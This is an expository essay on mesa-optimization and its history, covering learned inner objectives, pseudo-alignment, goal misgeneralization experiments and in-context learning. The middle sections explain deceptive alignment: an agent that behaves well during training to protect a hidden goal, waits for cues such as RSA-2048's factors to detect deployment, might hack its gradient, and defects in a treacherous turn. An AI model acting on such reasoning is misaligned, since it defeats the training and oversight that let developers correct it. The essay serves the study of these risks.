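Programmers choose the base objective but cannot write the mesa-objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues summarized the relationship in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

The first expression describes training, which chooses the weights $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. The second describes the trained system, which, given those weights, follows the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective. Training evaluates only the policy, not the mesa-objective, so it does not favor either of two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy. The paper cites a forthcoming work by van Merwijk, one of the paper's authors, for this formula.

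In one of the examples, pressing a button during training always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent whose objective is to press the button and one whose objective is to light the lamp will both press as often as they can and earn the same reward. A careful observer could tell from the ten-second delay that the reward comes from the lamp, so the data identifies the right objective. But training favors neither agent, because it compares them by their results, which are identical.

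#### Robots that clean for the wrong reasons

Hubinger and colleagues divided pseudo-alignment into proxy alignment, approximate alignment and suboptimality alignment. Most of their examples are cleaning robots that do a good job during training.

One robot wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping makes floors clean, so it scores well. If it later discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again, it will do so. The paper calls this *side-effect alignment*, because a clean floor is a side effect of what the robot wants:

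$$O_{\text{mesa}} \rightarrow O_{\text{base}}$$

Another robot wants as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so it cleans the floor as a means to an end. After training, it may find a potted plant and vacuum up the soil. This is *instrumental alignment*, with the arrow reversed:

$$O_{\text{base}} \rightarrow O_{\text{mesa}}$$

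Both are special cases of proxy alignment, in which some factor $X$ increases both objectives in the training environment. They correspond closely to Christiano's upstream and downstream daemons. "Risks from Learned Optimization" cites the post under which he had drawn that distinction, but cites it for a conjecture about circuits.

In *suboptimality alignment*, a system behaves well because of a mistake or limitation, so improving its understanding can cause trouble. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence might clean well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. If it learns some physics, it will stop cleaning and might look for a better way to destroy things. A more ordinary example is a system that at first knows only a simple strategy, which happens to be harmless, but after running for long enough finds a complicated,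 harmful one.

In *approximate alignment*, the mesa-objective is a slightly inaccurate copy of the base objective because the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. A robot that could distinguish only ten levels of dirtiness would be approximately aligned with a reward that depended on the exact amount of dirt. A larger network could reduce the error, but it would also be more capable of running an optimizer.

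#### Why a proxy can do better than the real objective

The two-level formula explains how a wrong objective can survive training, but not why training would select one. The formula assumes that the system finds the best possible policy for its objective, whereas a proxy helps only an agent too limited to do so, as in Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg's work on rewards.

The paper's main argument for proxies doesn't depend on the assumption. Suppose a system can do 1,000 steps of computation before each action, and working out how different results would affect the base objective takes 900 of them. That leaves 100 for comparing plans. If training has already found a reliable proxy that is easy to measure, the system can use nearly all 1,000 steps to compare plans. Hubinger and colleagues called finding the proxy during training *pre-computation*. The proxy must keep a fairly stable relationship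 with the base objective, but even an imperfect one can produce better results.

A complex environment makes proxies more attractive, because they save more computation and there are more of them to choose from. Proxies may also come first because of the order in which a system learns. To pursue the base objective through a proxy, a system has to know how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the base objective. The second is useless without the first, so gradual training would tend to teach the first one earlier. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected a mesa-optimizer to become good at pursuing proxies before it became robustly aligned, if it ever did.

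More varied training could remove wrong objectives by presenting situations in which they lead to bad results, but there are many to remove. If objectives are strings of bits and shorter ones are easier for training to reach, there are about a thousand objectives shorter than a 10-bit one and about a million shorter than a 20-bit one. Developers would need every one of these to fail somewhere in training. A single situation can rule out many objectives at once, so developers would not need a separate situation for each, but the task still becomes harder very quickly as the base objective becomes more complicated.

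### Knowing the objective without adopting it

With extensive training, a system may eventually need an accurate representation of the base objective to keep scoring well on a wide range of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues described two ways to acquire one, and credited the distinction to Christiano. In *internalization*, training adjusts the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. In *modelling*, the system learns what the base objective is, as a fact about its world, but its own goal does not change.

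A system that models the base objective without adopting it can use this knowledge to score well in pursuit of a different goal. The paper introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for this and illustrated it with a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The robot knows that it will go through five episodes, that the first two are training, and that if it goes to B in either of those two, training will permanently change its goal to A.

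- If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes it at once. It reaches B once in total.
- If it goes to A twice, its goal survives training. It then goes to B in the three remaining episodes.

Three is better than one, so the robot does what its trainers want until training ends. In the two training episodes, it behaves exactly like a robot that really wants to reach A.

The example depends on how much training changes the robot after a mistake. Ordinary gradient descent makes only a small change after any one error, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged elsewhere in the paper. Suppose each visit to B in training changes the robot's goal with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it intact. Going to A in the first episode and B in the second then yields an average of $1 + 3(1-q)$ visits to B. When $q$ is below 1/3, this is more than the three visits the robot would get by going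 to A throughout training, so it does better by going to B openly during training, which gives its trainers something to correct. With $k$ episodes after training instead of three, the threshold is $1/k$. A system that expected a thousand episodes after training would have a reason to deceive even if the risk of modification were only slightly above one in a thousand.

#### Three conditions

Hubinger and colleagues proposed three conditions for deceptive alignment, and all of them have to hold:

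1. The system's objective extends across parameter updates, meaning that it cares about what happens after training next changes its weights. A system that cares only about the current episode has no reason to protect its goal and will pursue it immediately.
2. The system can model the fact that it is being selected for some base objective, and has some idea of what the objective is. Otherwise it sees no connection between its behaviour now and its opportunities later. It need not know that gradient descent exists.
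3. The system expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training will end or because it can do something to end it. If the threat were permanent, good behaviour would never pay off.

A footnote in another version loosens the first condition to require only some way of gaining more by defecting later than now.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" presented the first condition as the most obscure. It was unclear when training would encourage such long-lasting goals, though the likeliest case seemed to be a task that itself requires planning across episodes. A system could meet the second condition while learning an ordinary task. For example, one that forecasts the share prices of technology companies might receive data on current AI methods and could learn from it how systems like itself are trained. For the third, a system would only need to think it possible that the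 pressure will stop one day. If it mistakenly believed that it had already escaped, it would reveal itself.

#### An agent that cannot tell when training is over

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a deceptive system could still gamble on defecting even if developers made training and deployment indistinguishable. They returned to the grid and supposed that the robot cannot tell which episode it is in. The robot then resembles the "absent-minded driver" of game theory, who has to turn off at a particular exit but cannot remember whether he has already passed an earlier one. It cannot plan to behave well twice and then defect, so it has to choose a single probability $p$ of going to B in every episode.

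The expected number of visits to B can be worked out from the rules above. The robot goes to B in the first episode with probability $p$, and training then changes it. If it went to A, it goes to B in the second episode with probability $p$. If it went to A both times, which has probability $(1-p)^2$, it has three free episodes and reaches B in a fraction $p$ of them. The total is

$$V(p) = p + (1-p)\,p + 3p\,(1-p)^2 = 5p - 7p^2 + 3p^3$$

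The paper gives the best probability as about 0.61, but with these payoffs the slope of $V$ is $5 - 14p + 9p^2$, which is zero at $p = 5/9$, or about 0.56. The difference matters little, because the expected number of visits is 1.13 in either case. That is more than the robot gets by never going to B (0) or always going there (1), but far less than the three visits available to a robot that can detect when training is over.

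The same calculation for longer periods is more reassuring in one respect and less so in another. With $T$ training episodes and $k$ free ones, the best probability is

$$p = \frac{T + k}{k\,(T + 1)}$$

For 20 training episodes and 30 free ones, this is about 0.08. A long training period therefore makes an uncertain agent much more cautious, so it takes fewer harmful actions but also gives developers fewer chances to notice that anything is wrong.

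Removing every detectable difference between training and deployment is probably impossible. The paper lists several clues a system might use, such as having more memories than it could have formed in training. Another clue comes from Christiano's 2019 post *Worst-case guarantees*. A system could wait until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody could produce them during training, so seeing them would show that training had ended.

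Daniel Filan asked on AXRP why developers could not simply train a system on the situations where they meant to use it. Hubinger answered that the world keeps changing, if only because the date advances. Continued training does not remove the problem either, because the system acts on each new case before anyone can correct it, and the correction comes too late if the action cannot be undone.

### What happens to a hidden goal

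Once a system is deceptive, training puts much less pressure on its objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished two cases. A system that still partly pursues its own goal during training makes mistakes that training can correct. When a system cooperates completely, its goal has almost no effect on its outputs, and they suggested that the goal might then "crystallize", changing little except through random drift. This resembles the shielding that Ackley and Littman saw in their simulated population, where good inborn behaviour protected a bad evaluation network from selection, but the deceptive system in the 2019 paper behaves well on purpose.

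A footnote adds that a deceptive system might try to "hack" its own gradient by arranging its workings so that any change to its goal would make its performance worse. Gradient descent would then leave the goal unchanged. The footnote doesn't explain how a network could do this.

Besides deception, extensive training could produce internal or corrigible alignment. Internalization would produce what the paper calls an *internally aligned* system. In *corrigible alignment*, the system's goal points to its model of the base objective, so it pursues that objective as it understands it and revises its behaviour as it learns more. The name comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, who used the word for an AI that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. The 2019 meaning is narrower, because a corrigibly aligned system defers to the base objective and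 need not accept correction from the people who chose that objective, even if they chose badly.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that deception might be easier to reach than either form of real alignment. A goal that points to a model of the base objective is useful only if the system already has that model, and a system that has one may already have become deceptive. This argument assumes that all three conditions for deception hold by then. If the system acquires long-term goals only late in training, training may already have corrected its objective. They described the outcome as a race between how fast the system works out what training is rewarding and how fast training changes its goal.

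Many features of training push in more than one direction at once, according to the paper:

| Feature of training | Inner search | Proxy goals | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for short descriptions | More likely | More likely, since many proxies are simpler than the base objective | Favoured over internal alignment, because the system can look up parts of the base objective in its environment |
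| Pressure for short running times | Less likely | More likely if there is inner search | Less likely, because looking for chances to defect takes time |
| More expressive networks | More likely | Approximation errors less likely | Effect unclear |

A developer who penalizes long computations to prevent mesa-optimizers may therefore make any that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy. The table doesn't quantify any of its entries, so it cannot show which effect would be larger in a real system.

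### Defection and the treacherous turn

Hubinger and colleagues called the moment when a deceptive system starts to pursue its own goal "defection". They identified its most extreme form, where the system manipulates its programmers or works around them, with the treacherous turn in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough to turn against its makers.

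The deceptive robot on the grid changes its behaviour for a different reason. Training stops after the second episode, which ends the threat to the robot's goal, but the robot is no stronger than before. An AI might therefore defect while it was still weak enough for people to stop it. Both accounts apply if the system is capable enough to remove the threat itself, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software that trains it.

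The paper relies on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) to explain how defection could become a catastrophe. Hubinger and colleagues equated Christiano's "influence-seeking systems" with deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers. In this scenario, people could probably recover if a few such systems failed, even if they ran important infrastructure. As society came to depend on more of them, a war or a natural disaster might cause many to defect together, and recovery would then be impossible. On AXRP, Hubinger used the same post to describe a chain reaction in which one system's failure puts others into situations unlike any they were trained for.

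The paper also relates deception to "adversarial Goodhart", from a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Garrabrant. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. In the adversarial version, an agent with other goals exploits the measure that a regulator relies on. In deception, the regulator is the base optimizer, and the measure is performance in training.

### New arguments and stated doubts

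Writers had already described searches that produce agents, goals that serve as proxies for a criterion, and agents that perform well to survive selection. Hubinger and colleagues combined these ideas in one account of an ordinary trained network. They separated inner from outer alignment, which meant that even a perfectly chosen reward function would leave a problem to solve. In their account, an agent that performs well to survive selection does so to protect its goal from modification, a motive that Christiano's simulated reasoners lacked.

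The paper reports no experiments. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing it at the time would require an artificial set-up.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that its arguments are uncertain. It describes its model of inner search as a toy with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". It applies the word "speculative" to the work as a whole, to its analysis of how deception develops during training, and to a conjecture, based on Christiano's question about minimal circuits, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. It states confidently, however, that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

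According to the conclusion of "Risks from Learned Optimization", inner alignment is not a concern if advanced systems are very unlikely to become mesa-optimizers. If mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to prevent, developers will have to solve both inner and outer alignment. If they are likely but preventable, it may be best not to build them. A system that does not optimize might also be safer to train on an imperfect objective, because it would be less likely to push that objective to a harmful extreme.

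## How the term changed after 2019

After 2019, researchers used the word "mesa-optimizer" in two ways. Many alignment researchers came to care mainly about trained systems with the wrong goal, whether or not those systems searched for ways to reach it. Machine-learning researchers kept the idea of an optimizer inside a network but applied it to one with an ordinary, intended goal. Earlier work on evolved agents with inherited desires looks like an ancestor of the first use, while the fixed-weight learners of 1990 and 2001 look like ancestors of the second.

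### A lander that steers towards red

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a mesa-optimizer to search internally. Matthew Barnett, an early critic, argued that the danger does not depend on this. In the Alignment Forum post *malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett describes a simulated lunar lander that earns rewards for touching down on landing pads. Two flags mark every real pad, but in training the pads also all happen to be red. The agent could learn a short list of rules:

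- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right one at 50.
- If it is to the right, swap the two settings.
- If it is directly below, run both at 35 per cent.

If the pads are later blue and one crater is red, the lander will fly skilfully to that crater. Like the maze agent, it is still competent but no longer serves the intended goal, even though it never compares possible actions. Barnett wanted researchers to worry about "malign generalization", in which a system behaves so badly in new conditions that complete failure would have been better. Misaligned mesa-optimizers would be a special case of this.

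A few thruster rules pose no danger, so Barnett also described a more capable agent of the same type. It would recognize its situation and call a suitable subroutine, such as one that proves a theorem or finds the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines would search, but failures could come from other parts of the agent. For example, a delivery robot might plan perfect routes but still take parcels to the wrong house because it has a fixed rule that customers live behind red doors.

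Hubinger replied beneath the post that such an agent is still an optimizer, with an objective that depends on a switch. He also thought, though he was uncertain, that an agent would need optimization to become capable enough to be a serious risk. Barnett described a person who agrees to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, and asked what objective that person is maximizing. We could always write down an objective, but like the bottle cap's, it would only restate the behaviour.

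The dispute matters for inspecting networks for bad goals. If dangerous networks are optimizers, developers may be able to find the objective and check it, but there may be no single objective to find if a wrong goal is spread across many rules. Hubinger thought a fixed list of cases would be fairly easy to read. He worried more about an objective that keeps changing as the agent optimizes, as human goals seem to.

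Humans fit the 2019 definition awkwardly, though they are its standard example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer. People mostly act on habit and consider only a few options at a time, and nobody has found an explicit objective function in the brain. One of the paper's co-authors responded that he was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, but not the claim that their goals generally differ from the reward. Another comment, listed in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, recommends one of Mikulik's own posts partly because it plays down "the mechanism of optimisation". So search was not always the main concern, even among the people who introduced the term.

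### Searching and steering

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski proposed a different way to divide optimizers, into selection and control processes. A selection process tries out or simulates many candidates and keeps the best, as a route planner does. A control process steers as events unfold, without such trial runs, as a thermostat does. Demski pointed out that the 2019 definition covers selection but not control.

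Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks and called the two types mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers. Although a simple controller such as a thermostat has no model of the world with which to plan a deception, Demski doubted that mesa-controllers were less dangerous, because some networks had learned to run their own reinforcement learning. Even if a network like this doesn't compare plans, its inner learning process can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour nobody has seen before.

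But it is hard to say when a network contains a learning process, as Demski showed with an example about weather. Suppose rain always lasts exactly two days. A network that predicts the weather will learn this, and nobody would call it an inner learner. If longer wet spells are more likely to continue, the same network will get better at predicting rain with each wet day, even with frozen weights. If the pattern itself keeps changing, the network has to infer the current pattern from recent days, and its model of the weather begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. The series has no obvious point at which an optimizer appears.

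Demski first called the reinforcement learning results significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing systems. After other researchers commented, Demski revised this to "only a small amount of evidence", but still ended up with a higher estimate of how often inner alignment problems would occur.

### The 2020 definitions

Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, tried to settle the vocabulary by giving the broader problem its own name. The post appeared on 9 November 2020. It uses the *behavioral objective*, the goal that an observer would infer from what a system does, and distinguishes these properties:

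| Property | What it requires | Which systems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Objective robustness | Perfect pursuit of the behavioral objective would do nothing seriously bad by the standard of the base objective | All trained systems |
| Capability robustness | The system still pursues its behavioral objective well in new situations | All trained systems |
| Inner alignment | Perfect pursuit of the mesa-objective would do nothing seriously bad by the standard of the base objective | Mesa-optimizers only |

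Barnett's lander has capability robustness but lacks objective robustness. Inner alignment does not apply to the lander because it has no mesa-objective. Hubinger classed deceptive alignment as an inner alignment problem because he assumed that deception requires a mesa-optimizer. Without that assumption, deceptive alignment becomes a problem of objective robustness.

One reader of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* found the definitions confusing without mathematics, citing the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's aims are good, so under these definitions the catastrophe should count as a failure of capability, but the researcher may be extremely capable. The new terms separated the wrong goal from the inner search but still relied on an undefined method of inferring a goal from behaviour.

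### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the broader problem experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first called it "objective robustness failure", then adopted the name *goal misgeneralization*, which Rohin Shah had suggested. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

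Their main test was CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

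During the agent's training, the layout of obstacles changed from level to level and only the coin's position stayed the same. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and moving it more often helped further.

Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it slightly less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have. This does not necessarily mean that it was pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, reports that a standard agent did 3.63 per cent better than expected, and suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The paper also describes an agent that generalized correctly after it continued learning in the test levels without access to the rewards there.

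Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it did not need |

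The cheese maze came from an idea of Hubinger's, and the keys and chests came from a 2019 post by Barnett, so the experiments grew directly out of the debate about mesa-optimizers.

#### An agent and its critic disagree

The CoinRun agent had two parts built on a shared network. The "actor" chose the moves, and the "critic" guided the actor's training by estimating future reward. Ackley and Littman's simulated organisms had a similar division between action and evaluation.

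Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of a level. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there. But the actor kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it reached the wall.

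This shows that trying to read a mesa-objective from a network's internals can mislead. The critic is the most obvious place to look for what the agent values, but a researcher who looked there would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

#### Goals without optimizers

Langosco and colleagues defined a goal-directed agent by its behaviour. Given a route $\tau$, they compared how probable it would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the system were a "device" that responds to its surroundings by fixed rules:

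$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

A system shows goal misgeneralization if, according to the measure, it is goal-directed on average in the new environment but its reward there is low. On a simple grid, the measure correctly classified a route to the goal's former location as goal-directed, and a route on which the system got lost as not goal-directed. However, the researchers generated these routes by rule, and calculating the measure for the CoinRun agent would have been impractical.

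They stated that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Their networks had no recurrent memory, and nobody checked whether the networks searched internally. A policy such as "always move right" does not require search.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They treated a system as having a goal in some setting if its behaviour there can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They added the condition that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting.

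"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the expert was replaced with one that visited them in a bad order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. An agent acting at random would have done far better.

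Under this definition, a "goal" can be very simple and need not involve a hidden plan. In another example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as $x + y - 3$. In each one, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns before answering. When the model was then given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues described the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The goal came from the ten examples in the prompt rather than from training.

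Shah and colleagues called mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization in which the system searches with an explicit objective. Langosco and colleagues instead treated the two as separate phenomena that can occur together, since a mesa-optimizer might have the right goal and still pursue it by undesirable means. Their view fits the original definition better, because Hubinger and colleagues allowed for mesa-optimizers whose goals match the base objective.

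The experiments also suggest different precursors. Langosco and colleagues cited 2010 work by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg to explain why an agent might learn a proxy. That work had found that a limited agent can do better with a reward other than the true one. On this reading, the 2010 work is an early study of the same problem, but it is a much weaker match if search is essential, because its agents were simple learners.

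### From examples to predictions

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 showed that goal misgeneralization happens, but many were designed to produce it. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave little information about how likely it was. Since then, researchers have tried to prevent it and to predict which goal an agent will acquire.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines what training should maximize. Ordinary training maximizes average reward. If the coin is in an unusual place in one level out of 1,000, an agent that ignores it and runs right still earns about 9.99 out of 10 on average, so there is little pressure to correct it. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward that the agent gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy $\pi$ whose worst level $\ell$ is least bad:

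$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\ell}\; \big[V^*(\ell) - V^{\pi}(\ell)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ is the best possible reward and $V^{\pi}$ is what the policy earns. In the unusual level, the agent that runs right has a regret of 10, so this criterion rules it out however rare the level is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the maximum regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods led to less of it than standard training, though they did not always find the minimax policy. The method also requires training levels in which the right and wrong goals conflict, or a way to generate them.

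In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. Of these, 96 learned one target and then another. In the tests, each agent made 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. A single score per object predicted, with 89.73 per cent accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores, which of two objects an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training.

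Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features the second target lacked. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco's agent had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The proxy an agent learns therefore seems to depend on details of its network and training. Brown and Young predicted much of this behaviour from an agent's training history by simulating how a few hidden preference values would change.

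A study from July 2026 moved the problem to language models. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Each question carried the label A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model chose between the characters about half the time each, so its answers followed a mixture of policies $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$:

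$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. The model acted as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B had the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning had mostly changed which existing policy the model used, rather than what it could do.

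Barzdukas and colleagues related this to deceptive alignment, because more training on one set of tasks could make a model more certain that other tasks are the real ones. However, their model does not reason about training. They built the conditional refusals into it themselves, so the experiment shows how such behaviour could survive training, not that training would create it.

By 2026 goal misgeneralization had become a standard term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites both papers that established it, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the concept to argue that an agent with a benign training goal will not reliably do what people meant.

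### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Machine-learning researchers meanwhile used "mesa-optimizer" for something quite different. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can improve at a task when its input contains examples, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that the network performs gradient descent while it processes the examples, and wrote that "trained Transformers become mesa-optimizers".

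Their clearest case is linear regression. The input contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new $x$ without its answer. A linear model predicts $Wx$, and its error on the examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert Wx_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^{T}, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{T}x)$$

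An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each other position, and adds up the "values" at those positions according to how well the keys match. In the simplified, linear form, its output is

$$P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^{T}q)$$

The two formulas are the same if the layer's weights set each key $k_i$ to $x_i$, each value $v_i$ to $y_i$ and the query $q$ to the new $x$, and if $P$ multiplies the sum by $\eta/N$.

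For example, if the rule is $y = 3x$, the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the query is $x = 4$, then the gradient step with $\eta = 0.4$ gives $W = 0.2 \times (3 + 12) = 3$ and a prediction of 12. The attention layer gets the same prediction without computing $W$. It multiplies the query by the keys 1 and 2 to get 4 and 8, multiplies these by the values 3 and 6, and scales the sum to get $0.2 \times (12 + 48) = 12$.

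The step size suits these two examples unusually well. With two copies of the example (1, 3), the same step would give $W = 1.2$, so a single step generally gives only a rough answer. Training can set $\eta$ to the value that works best on average. The sum of products $y_i x_i^T$ is the same kind of temporary table as in Schmidhuber's 1992 fast-weight networks, and von Oswald and colleagues wrote that they built heavily on that idea.

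#### What training found

The formula shows only that a transformer could do this, just as Cotter and Conwell's proof had shown that fixed-weight learning was possible. To find out whether training would produce it, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression tasks, each with a new random rule, ten examples and ten input variables. Training rewarded only accurate predictions for the new $x$.

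The trained layer's error was identical to that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and the two produced almost perfectly aligned linear models. The match held for inputs on a different scale from those in training. The learned weights also matched the hand-built ones, apart from rescalings that do not affect the output. Averaging the trained and hand-built weights gave a layer that performed equally well, which would be unlikely if the two layers used different methods.

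This is much more direct evidence about a learned algorithm than anyone had for the networks of 2001 or 2016. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) adds theoretical support by proving that a single gradient step is the best that one linear attention layer can do on such tasks.

With several layers, the trained networks beat plain gradient descent because they also transformed the inputs to make each step more effective. With additional components, they solved nonlinear problems by fitting a linear model to learned features. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) mentions later work showing that transformers can also carry out other standard methods, such as least squares and ridge regression. It also questions whether ordinary attention is suitable for learning general tasks in context.

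#### Whether language models do the same

von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models learn in context by similar means, but expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) lists some of the gaps. Practical transformers use a different form of attention, called softmax attention, and the analysis assumes linear regression and inputs that join each $x$ to its $y$. The original paper does offer evidence that early layers can learn to join them.

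In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They compared the effect of putting examples in the model's prompt with the effect of training it on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods changed its outputs in different ways, and the differences varied with the task and the number of examples.

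The order of the examples also affected language models and gradient descent differently. Order cannot matter in the regression formula, because the formula sums over the examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis for real language models. Their result counts against a simple match with gradient descent, but it does not rule out some other inner learning algorithm.

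#### An optimizer with an ordinary goal

Whether the single attention layer is an optimizer in the 2019 sense is debatable. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, but this layer carries out one fixed calculation and never compares candidate models. That calculation is also a weighted sum of past answers, with more weight on examples that resemble the new case. A deep network that improves its answer layer by layer is a more convincing optimizer.

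In either case, the inner objective is a regression loss, and training would tend to correct a different goal, as it would have in the networks of 2001. The result does not show knowledge of being in training, a reason to deceive, or a goal that conflicts with the training objective.

This use of the word ties mesa-optimization much more closely to the older literature on learned learning. Von Oswald and colleagues place their results in a line of work that includes Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, the Bengios' synaptic rules, Chalmers's evolved rules and the 2001 work of Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell. They mention the 2019 paper as the recent source of the name. A reader who learned the word from their paper could easily conclude that mesa-optimization was a new name for a subject already over thirty years old.

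*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), by many of the same researchers, extended the work from separate regression tasks to predicting the next item in a sequence. It also proposed a "mesa-layer", a network component that solves a regression problem on the sequence so far. *MesaNet* (2025) developed this layer into a language model and tested it on ordinary benchmarks of reading and reasoning. It was presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, according to the reference list of *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026).

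The designers of a mesa-layer choose its inner objective and write the procedure that minimizes it, whereas "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) used "mesa" for optimizers that emerge in training.

### Looking for plans in a Sokoban player

The research that comes closest to the 2019 definition began before the term existed. In January 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind published *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, about a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

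Unlike TreeQN or Universal Planning Networks, Guez and colleagues' network had no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It consisted of standard recurrent layers, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, that processed the image of the level several times before each move. It still solved more levels than systems with a structure designed for planning, and it solved even more when the researchers gave it extra time to compute before its first move.

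The benefit from extra time suggests planning, but this evidence is only behavioural, and a network might also use the time to recognize a difficult position more accurately. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network and found that it sometimes paced back and forth in difficult levels, which gave it more time to compute before a push.

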